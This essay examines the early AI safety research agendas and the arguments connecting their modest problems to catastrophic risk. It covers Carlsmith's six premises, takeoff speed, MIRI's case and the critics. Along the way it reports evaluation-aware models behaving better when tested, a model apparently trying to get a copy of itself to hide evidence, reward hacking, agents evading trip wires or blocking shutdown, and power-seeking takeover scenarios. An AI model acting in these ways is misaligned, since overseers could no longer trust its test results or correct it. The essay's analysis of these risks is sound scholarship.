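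Size mattered less than this comparison suggests. Ten times as many parameters added only about 0.07 to the score, whereas tuning a model to follow instructions added between 0.05 and 0.17. The largest gain from tuning was therefore as big as the gain from making a model more than a hundred times larger.

Researchers disagree about whether models' awareness of being evaluated increases predictably with size. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that it does in 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters, after excluding the Qwen family because its results looked anomalous. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) looked for internal signs of this awareness in 11 models from three families and did not find the predicted pattern. In two of the families, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma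 2, the signal did not reliably strengthen with size and sometimes weakened. The exclusion of Qwen may explain part of the disagreement, but it cannot explain the Gemma 2 results.

None of these studies covers models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, in which METR saw substantial awareness of its situation and reasoning about the test environment. Recognising a test is also different from behaving better because of it. If a model did both, however, safety tests would start to give misleading results. Suppose that a model misbehaves at a rate $b$ in real use, recognises a fraction $q$ of tests, and behaves perfectly whenever it recognises one. Testers will then observe a rate of

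$$b \times (1 - q)$$

If $b$ is 10% and the model recognises no tests, they observe misbehaviour in 10% of tests. If a later model recognises 90% of tests, they observe it in 1% and may think the problem has nearly gone away, although the model misbehaves in real use as often as before.

For this reason METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly. OpenAI had caught and reported the misbehaviour, including attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence. METR wrote that it might worry more about a future model that showed far fewer faults, because developers might have taught it to avoid detection. That makes the second premise harder to check as models improve, because a falling rate of reward hacking could mean either that the problem is fading or that researchers are losing the ability to see it.

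Amodei and colleagues foresaw part of this problem. They warned that a capable agent might recognise a trip wire and avoid it, but only in one sentence about the limits of that defence. Bostrom had already made the problem central to his argument, calling it the "treacherous turn". Leike and colleagues, who also started from advanced AI, built their "absent supervisor" environment to test a simple version of it. People who started by imagining powerful systems gave the problem more attention than those who started with the systems of 2016.

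Schulman and Steinhardt, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, helped write a new list five years later. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) set out four problems, partly in response to the arrival of very large models: making AI systems withstand hazards, identifying hazards, steering what the systems do, and reducing hazards when people use them. Much of the 2016 list fits under these broader headings. But the need for additions became clear only with new systems, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the same problems are visible at every level of capability.

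### Horses and cars

The third premise is that solutions carry over from weak systems to strong ones. A computer scientist objected in 2018 that these solutions may no longer be useful if people change how they build AI, and gave city horses as an example. In the 1890s, New York had more than 100,000 horses, whose manure spread disease and whose bodies often lay in the street. People paid sweepers to clear a path, set aside blocks for the manure, and built factories to turn dead horses into glue. All this work became irrelevant when cars replaced horses.

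The example shows two ways a solution can become useless. Manure stopped being a problem, so nobody needed solutions to it. Collisions remained a problem, but traffic lights and airbags have little in common with the ways people dealt with runaway horses. A safety method for AI could become useless in either way. Much of the research of 2016 assumed that engineers train a system before deploying it, that it learns by reinforcement, and that it has a definite objective. An AI that didn't fit these assumptions might have different faults, or the same faults might need different remedies.

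Amodei and colleagues partly answered this objection when they wrote that reinforcement learning and supervised learning (learning from examples labeled with the correct answers) were only illustrations, and that similar issues would probably arise in other kinds of AI. But the objection is mainly about solutions, which this answer doesn't address.

The leading AI systems have changed enough since 2016 to provide a fair test of whether the same safety problems arise at different levels of capability. In 2016, researchers who studied reward hacking worked mostly with agents in games and simulations. By 2026, they were studying language models first trained on enormous amounts of text, and reward hacking readily occurred in those models too.

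At least one solution also worked on more capable systems. Christiano, Amodei and others used people's choices between video clips to train agents to play Atari games and do a simulated backflip. The same method, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, became a standard way to train language models that can write programs and essays, which makes it the best evidence for the third premise.

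It also shows how limited that evidence is, because the method depends on a person who can tell which of two results is better. Anyone can see which simulated robot did the better backflip, but few people can spot a hidden flaw in 10,000 lines of code. Amodei and colleagues had already called this problem scalable oversight, and a method that worked on Atari does not solve it. Training of this general kind also seems to have unwelcome effects that nobody could have seen in an Atari agent. In one study, instruction tuning, which often includes human feedback, made models better at recognising tests. In another, it made them better at working out what a flawed test would accept.

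### Stronger than the overseer

AI could also become much more capable without any change in how people build it. The forum poster who quoted Dietterich and Horvitz on science fiction complained that they had not addressed the idea that superintelligence makes control qualitatively harder. On this view, a method can work well up to some level of capability and then fail, even if the design stays the same.

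Several of the methods in *Concrete Problems* have a limit of this sort, because each relies on something that a more capable system could take away:

| Method | What it relies on |
|---|---|
| A fixed rule that overrides a robot helicopter when it gets too near the ground | Engineers can list in advance everything that might go wrong |
| Asking a person to approve risky actions | The actions are few enough and slow enough for a person to judge |
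| A second AI that looks for flaws in the reward | The second AI is more powerful than the one it checks |
| A trip wire | The agent cannot tell the trap from a real weakness |

Amodei and colleagues pointed out all four limits themselves, so they did not believe that every solution carries over to more capable systems. They hoped that principled methods would last longer than quick fixes, which is plausible for some methods. If engineers fix a bug in the code that calculates a reward, no agent can exploit that bug, however intelligent it is, but a more intelligent agent may find another one.

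Someone who accepts all this can still defend the research by arguing that nobody needs to jump from a weak system to a superintelligence in one step, because researchers can test a method on each new generation of AI and repair it when it starts to fail. Amodei described this as his strategy in 2017. In *Aligning Massive Models*, Steinhardt (2023) was still trying to connect the failures of existing systems to those people fear in future systems.

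The repairs matter a great deal. Suppose that ten generations separate existing AI from superintelligence, and that a method has a 90% chance of surviving each step. The chance that it survives all ten without repair is

$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$$

so a method that looks reliable from one generation to the next will probably have failed by the end. If researchers have time to notice each failure and fix it, the prospects are much better. They need some warning between generations, and they need tests that the new system does not see through.

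The third premise therefore has the weakest support of the three. One important method has carried over from small systems to much larger ones, but nobody has tried any method on a system that greatly exceeds human ability. The premise also depends on takeoff speed, on which Amodei and colleagues took no position. If AI takes decades to go from human level to far beyond it, researchers can revise their methods many times. In a discontinuous takeoff, they would have to rely on the methods that had worked on the last system before the jump.

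## Which premises turn an accident into a catastrophe?

If the safety problems persist as AI improves and some of the remedies stop working, AI systems with misspecified objectives will misbehave. That isn't enough to establish Bostrom's conclusion that an existential catastrophe is likely, because people usually manage to turn off a misbehaving machine before it does much damage.

The agendas mostly argued that AI systems could misbehave. We can see which premises they left out about catastrophe by taking a harmless example from Amodei and colleagues and making it worse one premise at a time.

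### The robot that disables its camera

An office robot earns a reward when it sees no mess, so it disables its vision. The office gets dirty, somebody complains within a day or two, and a technician reconnects the camera.

If similar software had wider powers, such as control of hygiene in every hospital in a country, and was rewarded for detecting no contamination, it could shut off the sensors. Patients would then die of infections that nobody noticed in time. This would be a terrible accident, but the system would do nothing to prolong it, and the doctors who traced the infections could turn the sensors back on. Amodei and colleagues partly support the premise about powers, observing that machines in direct control of something like an industrial process can do harm that people "cannot necessarily correct or oversee".

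Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, compared the harm from an AI system that does not seek power to a plane crash or a nuclear meltdown. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread. Similarly, such a system can do only as much damage as its existing power allows, and it won't fight the people who come to stop it. Carlsmith found it hard to see how this kind of failure could grow to an existential scale before anyone contained it.

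The next premise is the ability to plan. A system that can predict what people will do may work out that a dead sensor will bring an engineer but a stream of plausible false readings will not. The fault then lasts longer because nobody knows about it. *Concrete Problems* hints at this when it suggests that the cleaning robot might also hide from people so that they can't tell it about new kinds of mess. But a robot could learn to do this by trial and error, without predicting anything.

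Planning enables the system to resist correction, but the system also needs a reason to do so. Suppose it earns one point for every hour in which it detects no contamination. If only the current eight-hour shift counts, it loses no points from a repair tomorrow and has no reason to interfere. If the next ten years count, it could lose up to 87,600 points from the repair, so it has a strong reason to stop the engineer. Amodei and colleagues mentioned the problem of agents that block their own shutdown only in a parenthesis, where they called it interesting in its own right.

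GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), an overview for the Open Philanthropy Project, mentions the possibility that a capable system would satisfy a bad objective by hacking itself and setting its own reward to the maximum, without threatening anyone. A robot that disables its camera has done something very similar, which makes it a slightly awkward example here. An argument that this leads to catastrophe has to explain why the robot would go on to guard the camera switch, and the explanation depends on how much of the future the robot's objective covers.

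The last premise is that the failure happens on a scale society cannot repair, so that people everywhere permanently lose control. This premise is needed because even a system that resists may lose. People can cut the power to the hospital software and go back to inspecting wards by eye, and hospitals abroad carry on as before. Carlsmith listed things a system would probably need to cause a failure on that scale, including computers to run on, money, secrecy, and either automated factories or people willing to work for it. People and other AI systems would be competing for the same things. Amodei and colleagues offered no argument for this premise, and wrote only that the risk of larger accidents was hard to gauge.

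### What the sudden jump did for Bostrom

Bostrom could cover much of this distance with one assumption, that AI would jump suddenly from roughly human level to far beyond it. Adamczewski (2019), in *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, identified three parts of Bostrom's case that depend on it:

- *One system gains decisive power.* A system only slightly ahead of its rivals would find it much harder to dominate them.
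- *Trial and error fails.* If capability rises slowly, engineers can find faults in weak systems and correct them before the systems become dangerous.
- *The treacherous turn.* If capability rises slowly, some systems will probably try to deceive people before they are any good at it, and get caught.

Without the jump, Bostrom still has the misspecified objective but has lost much of his reason for thinking that it will lead to catastrophe.

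Adamczewski reported that Katja Grace and Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, dropped the premise of a jump in AI capabilities but kept the alignment problem, the difficulty of getting AI systems to pursue what people want. They argued that if nobody solves this problem before advanced AI spreads through the economy, human values will gradually lose their influence over the future. For example, thousands of hospitals, banks and ministries might each rely on a system that pursues some measurable substitute for what they want. Each system would be useful enough that its owner would fall behind by switching it off. Fewer and fewer of the decisions that shape the world would then reflect what people care about, even if no single system were in control.

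Bostrom's version depends on a gap between the leading AI system and its nearest rival. Christiano and Grace's version requires only a gap between AI systems and people, which is easier to believe. But they had argued for it in much less detail, and Adamczewski thought they seemed undecided about whether the result would count as an existential risk. He also described newer arguments unrelated to alignment, such as the danger that AI would make war between great powers more likely, but he thought these risks were rarely existential.

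Carlsmith doubted that the case had shifted so much. He thought that the basic worry had stayed the same: advanced artificial agents would be very powerful, and if their objectives were bad, they might have reasons to disempower people. He separated five claims that writers on takeoff often run together:

- AI advances very quickly.
- It advances much faster than past trends would suggest.
- One group ends up far ahead of everyone else.
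- AI speeds up AI research, and progress explodes.
- One particular system repeatedly improves itself.

Some of these premises can be true while others are false. For instance, AI could advance quickly while several companies stay level with one another. Carlsmith thought any of the five could make the danger worse, but he assumed none of them.

The two accounts are compatible. The worry about powerful agents with bad objectives is older than the agendas, but the explanation of how such agents might come to dominate changed. So in 2016 Amodei and his co-authors could have argued that the stakes were catastrophic without predicting a discontinuous takeoff. They would have needed another explanation of how a bad objective could lead to a loss of control, and it would have been less developed than Bostrom's.

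### Aeroplane windows

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, at first found Bostrom's arguments convincing but later became one of their most careful critics. *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020) is a long interview with him about what changed his mind.

Garfinkel objected that the classic arguments assume a "brain in a box" scenario, in which AI has little effect on the world for years and then, within perhaps a day or a month, someone has a single system about as clever as a person at almost everything. Garfinkel thought it at least as plausible that AI systems would take over one task after another and slowly become more general. By the time one system could do everything a person can do, it would be far better than people at most tasks, and many other highly capable systems would exist. People would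 probably have seen smaller versions of its faults by then.

He also criticised the argument that AI will probably have harmful goals because most possible goals are harmful. Counting possible designs is a poor way to predict what engineers will build. If an aeroplane has 100 windows that can each be open or shut, all but one of the $2^{100}$ possible arrangements leave a window open, yet aeroplanes fly with their windows shut. To predict a technology, people have to ask whether the process that produces it favours safe designs.

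This is a good objection, but *Concrete Problems* partly answers it, because its examples concern the training process. In one, engineers who wanted a circuit that kept time got a radio, which is some evidence that training does not reliably favour the intended design. An open window is also easy to spot before take-off. Carlsmith agreed with Garfinkel that companies have strong reasons not to sell machines that plainly don't work. He was more worried about systems that are useful and behave well in every test, but would still seek power in some untested situation.

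The two men also drew different lessons from climate change. Garfinkel told Lempel and colleagues that people have not handled it well, but are much better off knowing about it in advance than waking up one day to a different climate. Carlsmith pointed out that scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to form a consensus in the 1980s, and that the problem was still getting worse. He gave three reasons why early warnings about AI might not be enough:

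1. People may notice a fault without knowing how to fix it. If developers punish a system for lying, they may teach it only to avoid lies that they would detect.
2. A more capable system is better at predicting which behaviour will get it corrected, so the warnings may become rarer even if nobody has solved the problem.
3. Some developers may carry on anyway, for profit or because they fear that a competitor will get there first.

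These points are compatible with Garfinkel's, since he did not claim that slow progress would solve everything. They show that slow progress gives people a chance to correct mistakes, and that it makes a catastrophe less likely only to the extent that they use the time well.

Garfinkel was not much happier with the newer arguments, many of which amounted to a couple of blog posts. He said that if the whole case depended on those posts, he would not feel comfortable recommending that people spend millions of dollars or change their careers. He still supported the continued expansion of AI safety as a field, because the concerns were plausible and few people were working on them. The agendas asked their readers to take roughly the same position, supporting the research without being convinced by the published case for catastrophe.

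### Six premises with numbers

Most versions of the argument leave unclear how much the conclusion depends on each step. Carlsmith split his version into six premises and gave each one a probability, assuming the earlier premises were true. The systems he had in mind outperform the best people at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. They also make plans in pursuit of objectives and understand how gaining or losing power would affect those plans.

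The table gives his original estimates and the chance that every premise up to that point is true. The last column shows how far *Research Priorities* and *Concrete Problems* support each premise.

| Premise, by 2070 | Estimate | Chance so far | Support in the two agendas |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% | Some: the chance is "non-negligible" |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% | Some: AI systems are gaining autonomy |
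| It is much harder to build ones that never seek power in unintended ways than ones that would, but look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% | Some: good objectives are hard to write down |
| Some of them seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | Some: capable systems may avoid being switched off |
| This permanently disempowers almost all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% | None |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | None |

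The arithmetic is right:

$$0.65 \times 0.80 \times 0.40 \times 0.65 \times 0.40 \times 0.95 \approx 0.051$$

The agendas support the premises only as far as a trillion-dollar disaster, but that is enough to justify the research they proposed. On these estimates, there is a 13.5% chance of a disaster on that scale by 2070. Research that lowered the chance by one hundredth of a percentage point would be worth $100 million, ten times Musk's gift, even if humanity were certain to recover. Arguing that the loss could be permanent requires a defense of the premise about disempowerment, which neither agenda provides.

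Carlsmith called his total "highly-unstable". Lowering every estimate by ten percentage points reduces it to 1.6%, and raising every estimate by ten points, stopping at 100%, increases it to 12.7%. By May 2022, about a year after he made the report public, he had raised his total to more than 10%. The numbers are useful mainly because people who disagree have to say which premise they dispute.

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) divides the argument differently. It maps its claims onto these premises and includes a separate claim that some AI systems will be able to distinguish training from real use. Like evaluation awareness, this ability matters mainly because it would help a power-seeking system avoid correction.

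Philosophers have also questioned the premise about disempowerment. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne discussed an objection to the idea that almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to seek power and so to destroy humanity. The objection is that an AI system might want power, but not strongly enough to wipe people out. A state can seek power without destroying all its competitors, perhaps because it cares at least a little about the people who live in them. They were sympathetic to the objection, and added that researchers were still working out how strong the argument for power-seeking is.

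The objection works better against extinction than against disempowerment. Carlsmith pointed out that no single person or institution rules the world, yet chimpanzees have no say in what happens to them. Many competing AI systems could leave people in the same position. People might survive, even comfortably, but they would have lost the ability to choose their own future. Someone who expected the systems to create a good future might not call this a catastrophe, which is one reason the last premise is not true by definition.

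### Stakes without a date

If nobody manages to build such systems until 2150, the argument in the table fails at its first premise, which has a deadline of 2070. The danger to people living then would be the same. Carlsmith chose 2070 because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether he was right, and he wrote that his main arguments did not depend on any particular period.

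Takeoff speed is a little different, because it affects how likely people are to correct their mistakes. A slow takeoff might lower several of the estimates in the table. But if people lost control for good, the loss would be just as large whether it took three days or thirty years. An author can therefore be agnostic about both timelines and takeoff speed and still argue that everything is at stake.

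If AI never gains much power, even the worst accident will fall short of an existential catastrophe, whatever we assume about dates or speed. AI might fail to gain power because its abilities level off, because people refuse to hand over important decisions, or because people defeat every system that misbehaves. An author who addresses none of these possibilities has not shown that the stakes are catastrophic.

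Saying openly that AI might gain great power is better than not mentioning it, because an author can be very uncertain about this and still have a case with enormous stakes. Someone who has no idea whether power-seeking AI could disempower humanity might give that premise any probability from 1% to 99%. With the other estimates unchanged, the total chance of catastrophe would then be between 0.1% and 12.7%. This range doesn't show that a catastrophe is likely, but even the low figure is one in a thousand, which many people would consider alarming for a loss that size.

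An author also doesn't have to predict superintelligence. The systems in the table don't have to beat people at nearly every task, and no single one has to dominate. Carlsmith deliberately set a lower bar than superintelligence because he thought even AI with uneven abilities could be dangerous if there was enough of it in important positions. Dietterich and Horvitz had made a similar point in 2015 about systems with access to weapons or financial markets. *Concrete Problems* could have argued for catastrophic stakes without mentioning superintelligence, but it would have had to discuss how much power AI might gain and whether people could take it back.

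### Every premise in the open

MIRI's staff have always included the catastrophe in their argument. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) takes a position on nearly everything the 2015–2017 agendas avoided. It argues that AI has no ceiling at human level, and that superintelligence will probably follow quickly once AI systems are as general as people. MIRI's researchers were unwilling to rule out AI more capable than any person within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if it took two decades.

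They then argue that such a system would pursue goals persistently, because long and difficult tasks require it. Their example is the chess program Stockfish, which has no feelings about its opponent but finds a new plan whenever the opponent blocks its current one. If a capable machine's goal is to move a ball up a hill, people who get in its way are obstacles in the same sense as a wall. Attempts to switch the machine off or change its goal are obstacles too.

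MIRI also responds to Garfinkel's point about aeroplane windows, arguing that developers train an AI system until it behaves well rather than choosing its goals directly, and that its goals may be only loosely related to what they rewarded. Evolution, for instance, favoured people who ate nutritious food, but people came to want sweetness and fat, and now they invent junk food. If training works similarly, it has no strong tendency to produce safe goals, even when developers know exactly what they want.

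MIRI's researchers conclude that extinction is the default outcome unless governments halt development, and its research leaders put the chance above 90% without an aggressive policy response. For the six premises in the table to give 90%, each would need a probability of about 98%, since $0.983^6 \approx 0.90$, which leaves little room for doubt about any of them. The comparison is rough, because MIRI does not divide its argument in the same way or set a deadline of 2070.

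Some of MIRI's evidence cannot support that much confidence. To show how quickly AI can pass human level, MIRI cites Go, where programs went from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest within a year. GiveWell had cited chess, where programs took decades to get from the level of the top few tens of thousands of players to beating everyone. The two games suggest opposite conclusions about takeoff speed, and neither is much evidence of whether a machine could win a contest with all of humanity, where people can act outside the rules.

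Readers can make such criticisms because MIRI states what it believes, whereas *Concrete Problems* makes no case for catastrophe that they could criticise.

### Did the agendas hide the larger claim?

A critic could say that this was deliberate. On this view, some of the authors were working on safety because they feared a catastrophe, but they wrote about cleaning robots in their agendas and let readers accept a modest claim without realising the fear that motivated it.

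The critic has some evidence. Amodei and Steinhardt were scientific advisors to the Open Philanthropy Project by August 2015, when GiveWell published its overview of the risks. *Concrete Problems* thanks Jessica Taylor, who led MIRI's machine-learning agenda, and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, and acknowledges a Future of Life Institute grant that supported Christiano. Several people connected to the paper clearly took the larger danger seriously, but the main text does not explain how the five problems might lead to it.

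But the authors and funders published these facts themselves, which is evidence against concealment. Ten months before *Concrete Problems* appeared, GiveWell set out Bostrom's argument, said the scenario could lead to human extinction, and thought it plausible enough to prepare for. The overview names both advisors. Steinhardt suggested that people might lose the ability to understand or intervene in complex autonomous systems, which could lead to a "loss of sovereignty" if such systems ran governments or economies. Amodei raised a different danger, that advanced AI could upset the military balance between nations, including nuclear deterrence.

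Two other people who worked on the agendas, Christiano and Daniel Dewey, had also written about the subject under their own names. *Concrete Problems* cites Christiano's online essays, *AI Control*, and two papers by Dewey on how to give machines the right goals. Dewey also co-wrote *Research Priorities*, which argued openly that a capable system would avoid being switched off. Readers could easily have found out what these people feared from their public writing.

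The agendas were also meant only to persuade colleagues to work on certain technical problems, and a reader who accepted that the problems were real and interesting had sufficient reason to do so. Arguing from premises the audience already accepts is honest, provided the conclusion follows from them. A doctor who believes that exercise prevents dementia can recommend it to a patient who doubts this, for the sake of his heart. She would be misleading him only if she denied her other reason, or if the exercise did nothing for his heart.

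The charge of concealment therefore fails, but the critic is right that *Concrete Problems* left out the premises that turn an accident into a catastrophe. GiveWell listed several things that would have to be true for people to lose control of advanced AI. The AI would need very broad abilities, it would have to act as an agent and not merely analyse data or give advice, and its greater intelligence would have to bring it greater power. GiveWell's staff described all of this as highly uncertain and still concluded that preparation was worthwhile. *Concrete Problems* could have included a similar list in a page without resolving that uncertainty.

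The omission matters most when people use support for the modest claim as evidence for the larger one, as happened with the open letter that accompanied *Research Priorities*. GiveWell was unsure whether the signatories meant to endorse research on loss of control, one of many topics in the attached document. It saw such an endorsement as a reason to take the problem more seriously, but it also saw reason to err on the side of concern if they had not meant to endorse the research, because that would suggest that qualified people were not examining the question.

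Each inference is reasonable alone, but together they mean that the letter would have counted in favour of preparing for the risk whatever its signers believed about it. More than 8,000 people agreed that AI should be robust and beneficial. Nobody had asked them whether AI could permanently disempower humanity, so their signatures are very weak evidence that it could.

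## Did the neutral framing persuade more people?

The case for safety research should have been easier for sceptical researchers to accept when it left out superintelligence, but nobody seems to have tested this directly. That would mean giving one group of researchers an agenda like *Concrete Problems*, giving a similar group the same agenda with an argument for catastrophe added, and comparing what each group worked on afterwards. The existing evidence is weaker: counts of papers, surveys of researchers, the story of one paper that discussed the danger openly, and a few small tests of different texts.

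### A growing field

More than 8,000 people signed the 2015 open letter. Research papers are better evidence that someone was persuaded to do the work, because they take months to write, while signing a letter takes only a minute.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reviewed the field as it stood in November 2023. They searched two large databases for papers on AI whose titles, abstracts or keywords included words such as "safe", "robust" or "align". They then followed citations from 11 papers they considered highly influential, including *Concrete Problems* and *Research Priorities*. They kept 383 of about 2,800 papers, and the number published each year had grown since 2016.

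The date is consistent with *Concrete Problems* having got researchers interested. But deep learning was spreading through industry in the same years, and Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh assume that this caused part of the growth. A company that puts a neural network in a car needs somebody to make the network reliable, even if nobody there has read a safety agenda.

The largest group of papers dealt with noise and outliers, such as mislabelled training examples that cause a classifier to fail. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, which is where Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh put the papers on existential risk. Their method partly explains this, since a search for "robust" will find papers on robustness, and they left out forum posts and most preprints. Still, engineers worried about noisy data long before 2016, so some of the growth may come from people who would have done the same work under another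 name.

The vocabulary of *Concrete Problems* also spread less widely than the paper's reputation suggests. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, two-thirds of them academics. Scalable oversight is one of the paper's five problems, yet 58% of the experts had never heard of it or knew only the name. For "instrumental convergence", Bostrom's point that almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to seek power, the figure was 63%. Nine years after the paper presented it in neutral terms, scalable oversight was therefore only slightly more familiar than an idea from the argument the paper left out, though some of the experts may have known the oversight problem by another name.

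### More support for safety research

In its surveys, AI Impacts asked researchers whether society should prioritize AI safety research more than it did at the time. In 2016, 49% of respondents said yes, compared with 69% in 2022 and 70% in 2023.

AI Impacts asked mostly the same questions in the last two of these surveys, but the sample grew from about 700 people to 2,778 and from two publication venues to six. Respondents rated the priority of safety research relative to its current level, so a researcher who wanted the same amount of it throughout would have become less likely to say "more" as the field grew. This makes the rise after 2016 more impressive.

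Advances in AI before the 2022 survey could explain that rise. By then, language models could write passable essays and computer code, but they also produced false statements and repeated prejudices from their training data. A researcher who saw this had a reason to want more safety research without reading anyone's argument for it. ChatGPT came too late to explain the rise. OpenAI released it at the end of 2022, a few months after that year's survey, and the figure hardly moved in the next one. The neutral framing may have helped, but the surveys can't separate its effect from the effect of the technology.

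### The charge of distraction

Some critics thought superintelligence drew attention away from more urgent problems, whether or not it was plausible. In 2016 Kate Crawford, a principal researcher at Microsoft, complained in the *New York Times* of "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". Baum (2016) quoted her that October in a column for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and listed such problems as race and gender bias in automated systems, excessive violence by military robots, and injuries from medical robots and self-driving cars.

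Baum answered that nobody had to choose between near and distant dangers, because three things would help with both. He argued that AI researchers should aim to benefit society instead of building technology for its own sake, that they should do more technical work on safety, and that governments should make policies for AI, which would require closer links with the people who build it. His technical example was preventing harmful side effects. A drone should kill terrorists but spare civilians, and a superintelligence should play the stock market but not attack anyone.

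This example is weaker than it looks, because a drone that mistakes a civilian for a terrorist needs better recognition, which a superintelligence would already have. The hard part with a superintelligence is getting it to act on what it knows people want. Baum's point about government is more convincing, since officials who understand AI can deal with biased software now and with more powerful systems later. But Crawford's complaint was about attention, and overlapping work doesn't fully answer it, because officials who spend time on human extinction still have less time for biased software.

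Neutral agendas were less open to this charge because their examples were cleaning robots and vacuum cleaners. But a critic with Crawford's priorities could still have thought that *Concrete Problems* addressed the wrong problems. It covers unintended harm, so it leaves out violence that an army intends its robots to commit.

The editors of *Nature* made the same complaint in 2023, when they urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. *Big bang, low bar* disputes their editorial. By that year, researchers could test part of the complaint.

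*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were, and how much they would matter. The table shows the effect of the existential headlines compared with no headlines, in points on each scale.

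| What participants rated | Earlier study | Repeat in June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks (1 to 5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 (not significant) |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | +0.36 (not significant) | +0.07 (not significant) |
| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | −0.42 (borderline) | +0.11 (not significant) |

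Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance and adjusted their results for the number of tests, because three or four would pass the usual 5% test by luck even if none of the effects existed. The only sign of distraction was the drop of 0.42 in how much people thought immediate harms would matter. It just missed significance after the adjustment and did not appear again in a larger sample. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

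This is fairly good evidence that a few frightening headlines do not make the public care less about bias or job losses, which removes one reason for keeping extinction out of a research agenda. But the participants were members of the public who answered questions right after reading, and Crawford's complaint applies at least as much to institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review that accepts the finding for individuals, leaves open whether such warnings shift funding, expertise or regulators' attention. The critics also lack good evidence. Some argue that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which then draw attention away from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and the faster development then made people worry about extinction.

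### Interesting problems and prestige

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh worried more about researchers than about the public. They argued that tying AI safety to existential risk could exclude people who care about safety for other reasons, mislead the public about what the field does, and lead people who reject the predictions of doom to oppose safety measures in general. They wanted to stop existential risk from defining the field, but not to play it down.

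Their review supports part of this. Most of the 383 papers dealt with faults in existing systems, so a definition of AI safety that required an interest in extinction would exclude most of them. But a review of published papers cannot show how many people the association with extinction drove away, because those people wrote no papers for it to include.

Dan Hendrycks had acted on the same worry four years earlier, as lead author of the 2021 agenda *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*. He explained its wording in a note for the Alignment Newsletter. He wanted more than a third of machine learning researchers to work on safety, and he thought an agenda concerned only with AGI would never attract that many, since most academics would consider it a "nonstarter". He and his co-authors avoided the term "AGI" so that they wouldn't alienate readers, and they hinted at existential risks or wrote "permanent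 catastrophe" instead. Hendrycks planned to win researchers over with interesting problems and by making safety work prestigious, rather than with "alignment philosophy arguments".

Hendrycks made his strategic motive explicit, whereas such a motive is hard to prove for *Concrete Problems*. He said he would have enjoyed discussing at length how detecting anomalies could reduce existential risks, but he left this out of the paper for the sake of his audience. He did explain in the newsletter how each problem related to existential risk, so people who already feared a catastrophe could read his reasons there. For example, making models honest was a way to avoid many treacherous turns.

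In the paper, Hendrycks and colleagues needed another argument for starting early. They cited a report for the US Defense Department which found that engineers make about 75% of the most critical safety decisions early in a system's development. The designers of the internet ignored security at the start, and decades of repairs have not made it fully secure. Competition also tempts companies to cut corners, as Boeing did with the 737 MAX, whose two crashes killed 346 people.

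Readers have to accept much less for this argument than for the insurance argument in *Research Priorities*. They need only believe that people will use machine learning where mistakes have serious consequences, and don't have to assign a probability to superhuman AI. However, the 75% figure describes the development of a single system, and nobody in 2021 could say whether the field was at an early stage in developing the AI that would matter most.

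Hendrycks's forecast of how researchers would react was plausible, but he gave no data. He added that it would be harder to get researchers to deal with unfamiliar risks if they did not first learn to deal with existing ones. Under this argument, the neutral case is a first step towards the larger one, a claim researchers can partly check with surveys.

### A paper that mentioned losing control

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann took nearly the opposite approach in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022). They wrote for machine learning researchers and drew on evidence from existing systems, but their subject was AGI. They argued that AGI trained in the usual way could learn to deceive people to get higher rewards, acquire goals that carried over to situations outside its training, and seek power in pursuit of those goals. They warned in their abstract that misaligned AGIs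 "might irreversibly undermine human control over the world".

Ngo and his coauthors submitted the paper to the 2023 meeting of ICML, a major machine learning conference. The reviewers reportedly liked it, but a conference chair overruled them because it was "too speculative". Ngo complained on Twitter that ICML accepted position papers, yet had called this one "unpublishable" without more "objectively established technical work". This is one side's account of the decision, quoted in a Reddit thread that mocked it, *Richard Ngo submits rationalist mythology as ICML conference paper*, whose author thought the chair was right.

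A different leading conference, ICLR, published the paper in 2024. In that version, Ngo and colleagues described it as a position paper on the "technical difficulty" of giving hypothetical AGI systems the right goals. The abstract no longer mentioned human control over the world and ended with the milder warning that such systems would be difficult to align and might appear aligned when they were not.

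The milder tone may partly explain why the paper was accepted, but too much else had changed to be sure. Different people judged it, and the authors had revised it. In May 2023, soon after the rejection, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war, which made the subject much more respectable. The shorter abstract does not show that the paper had dropped the argument about control. The published abstract still discussed AGI and deception, which Hendrycks's strategy would have ruled out.

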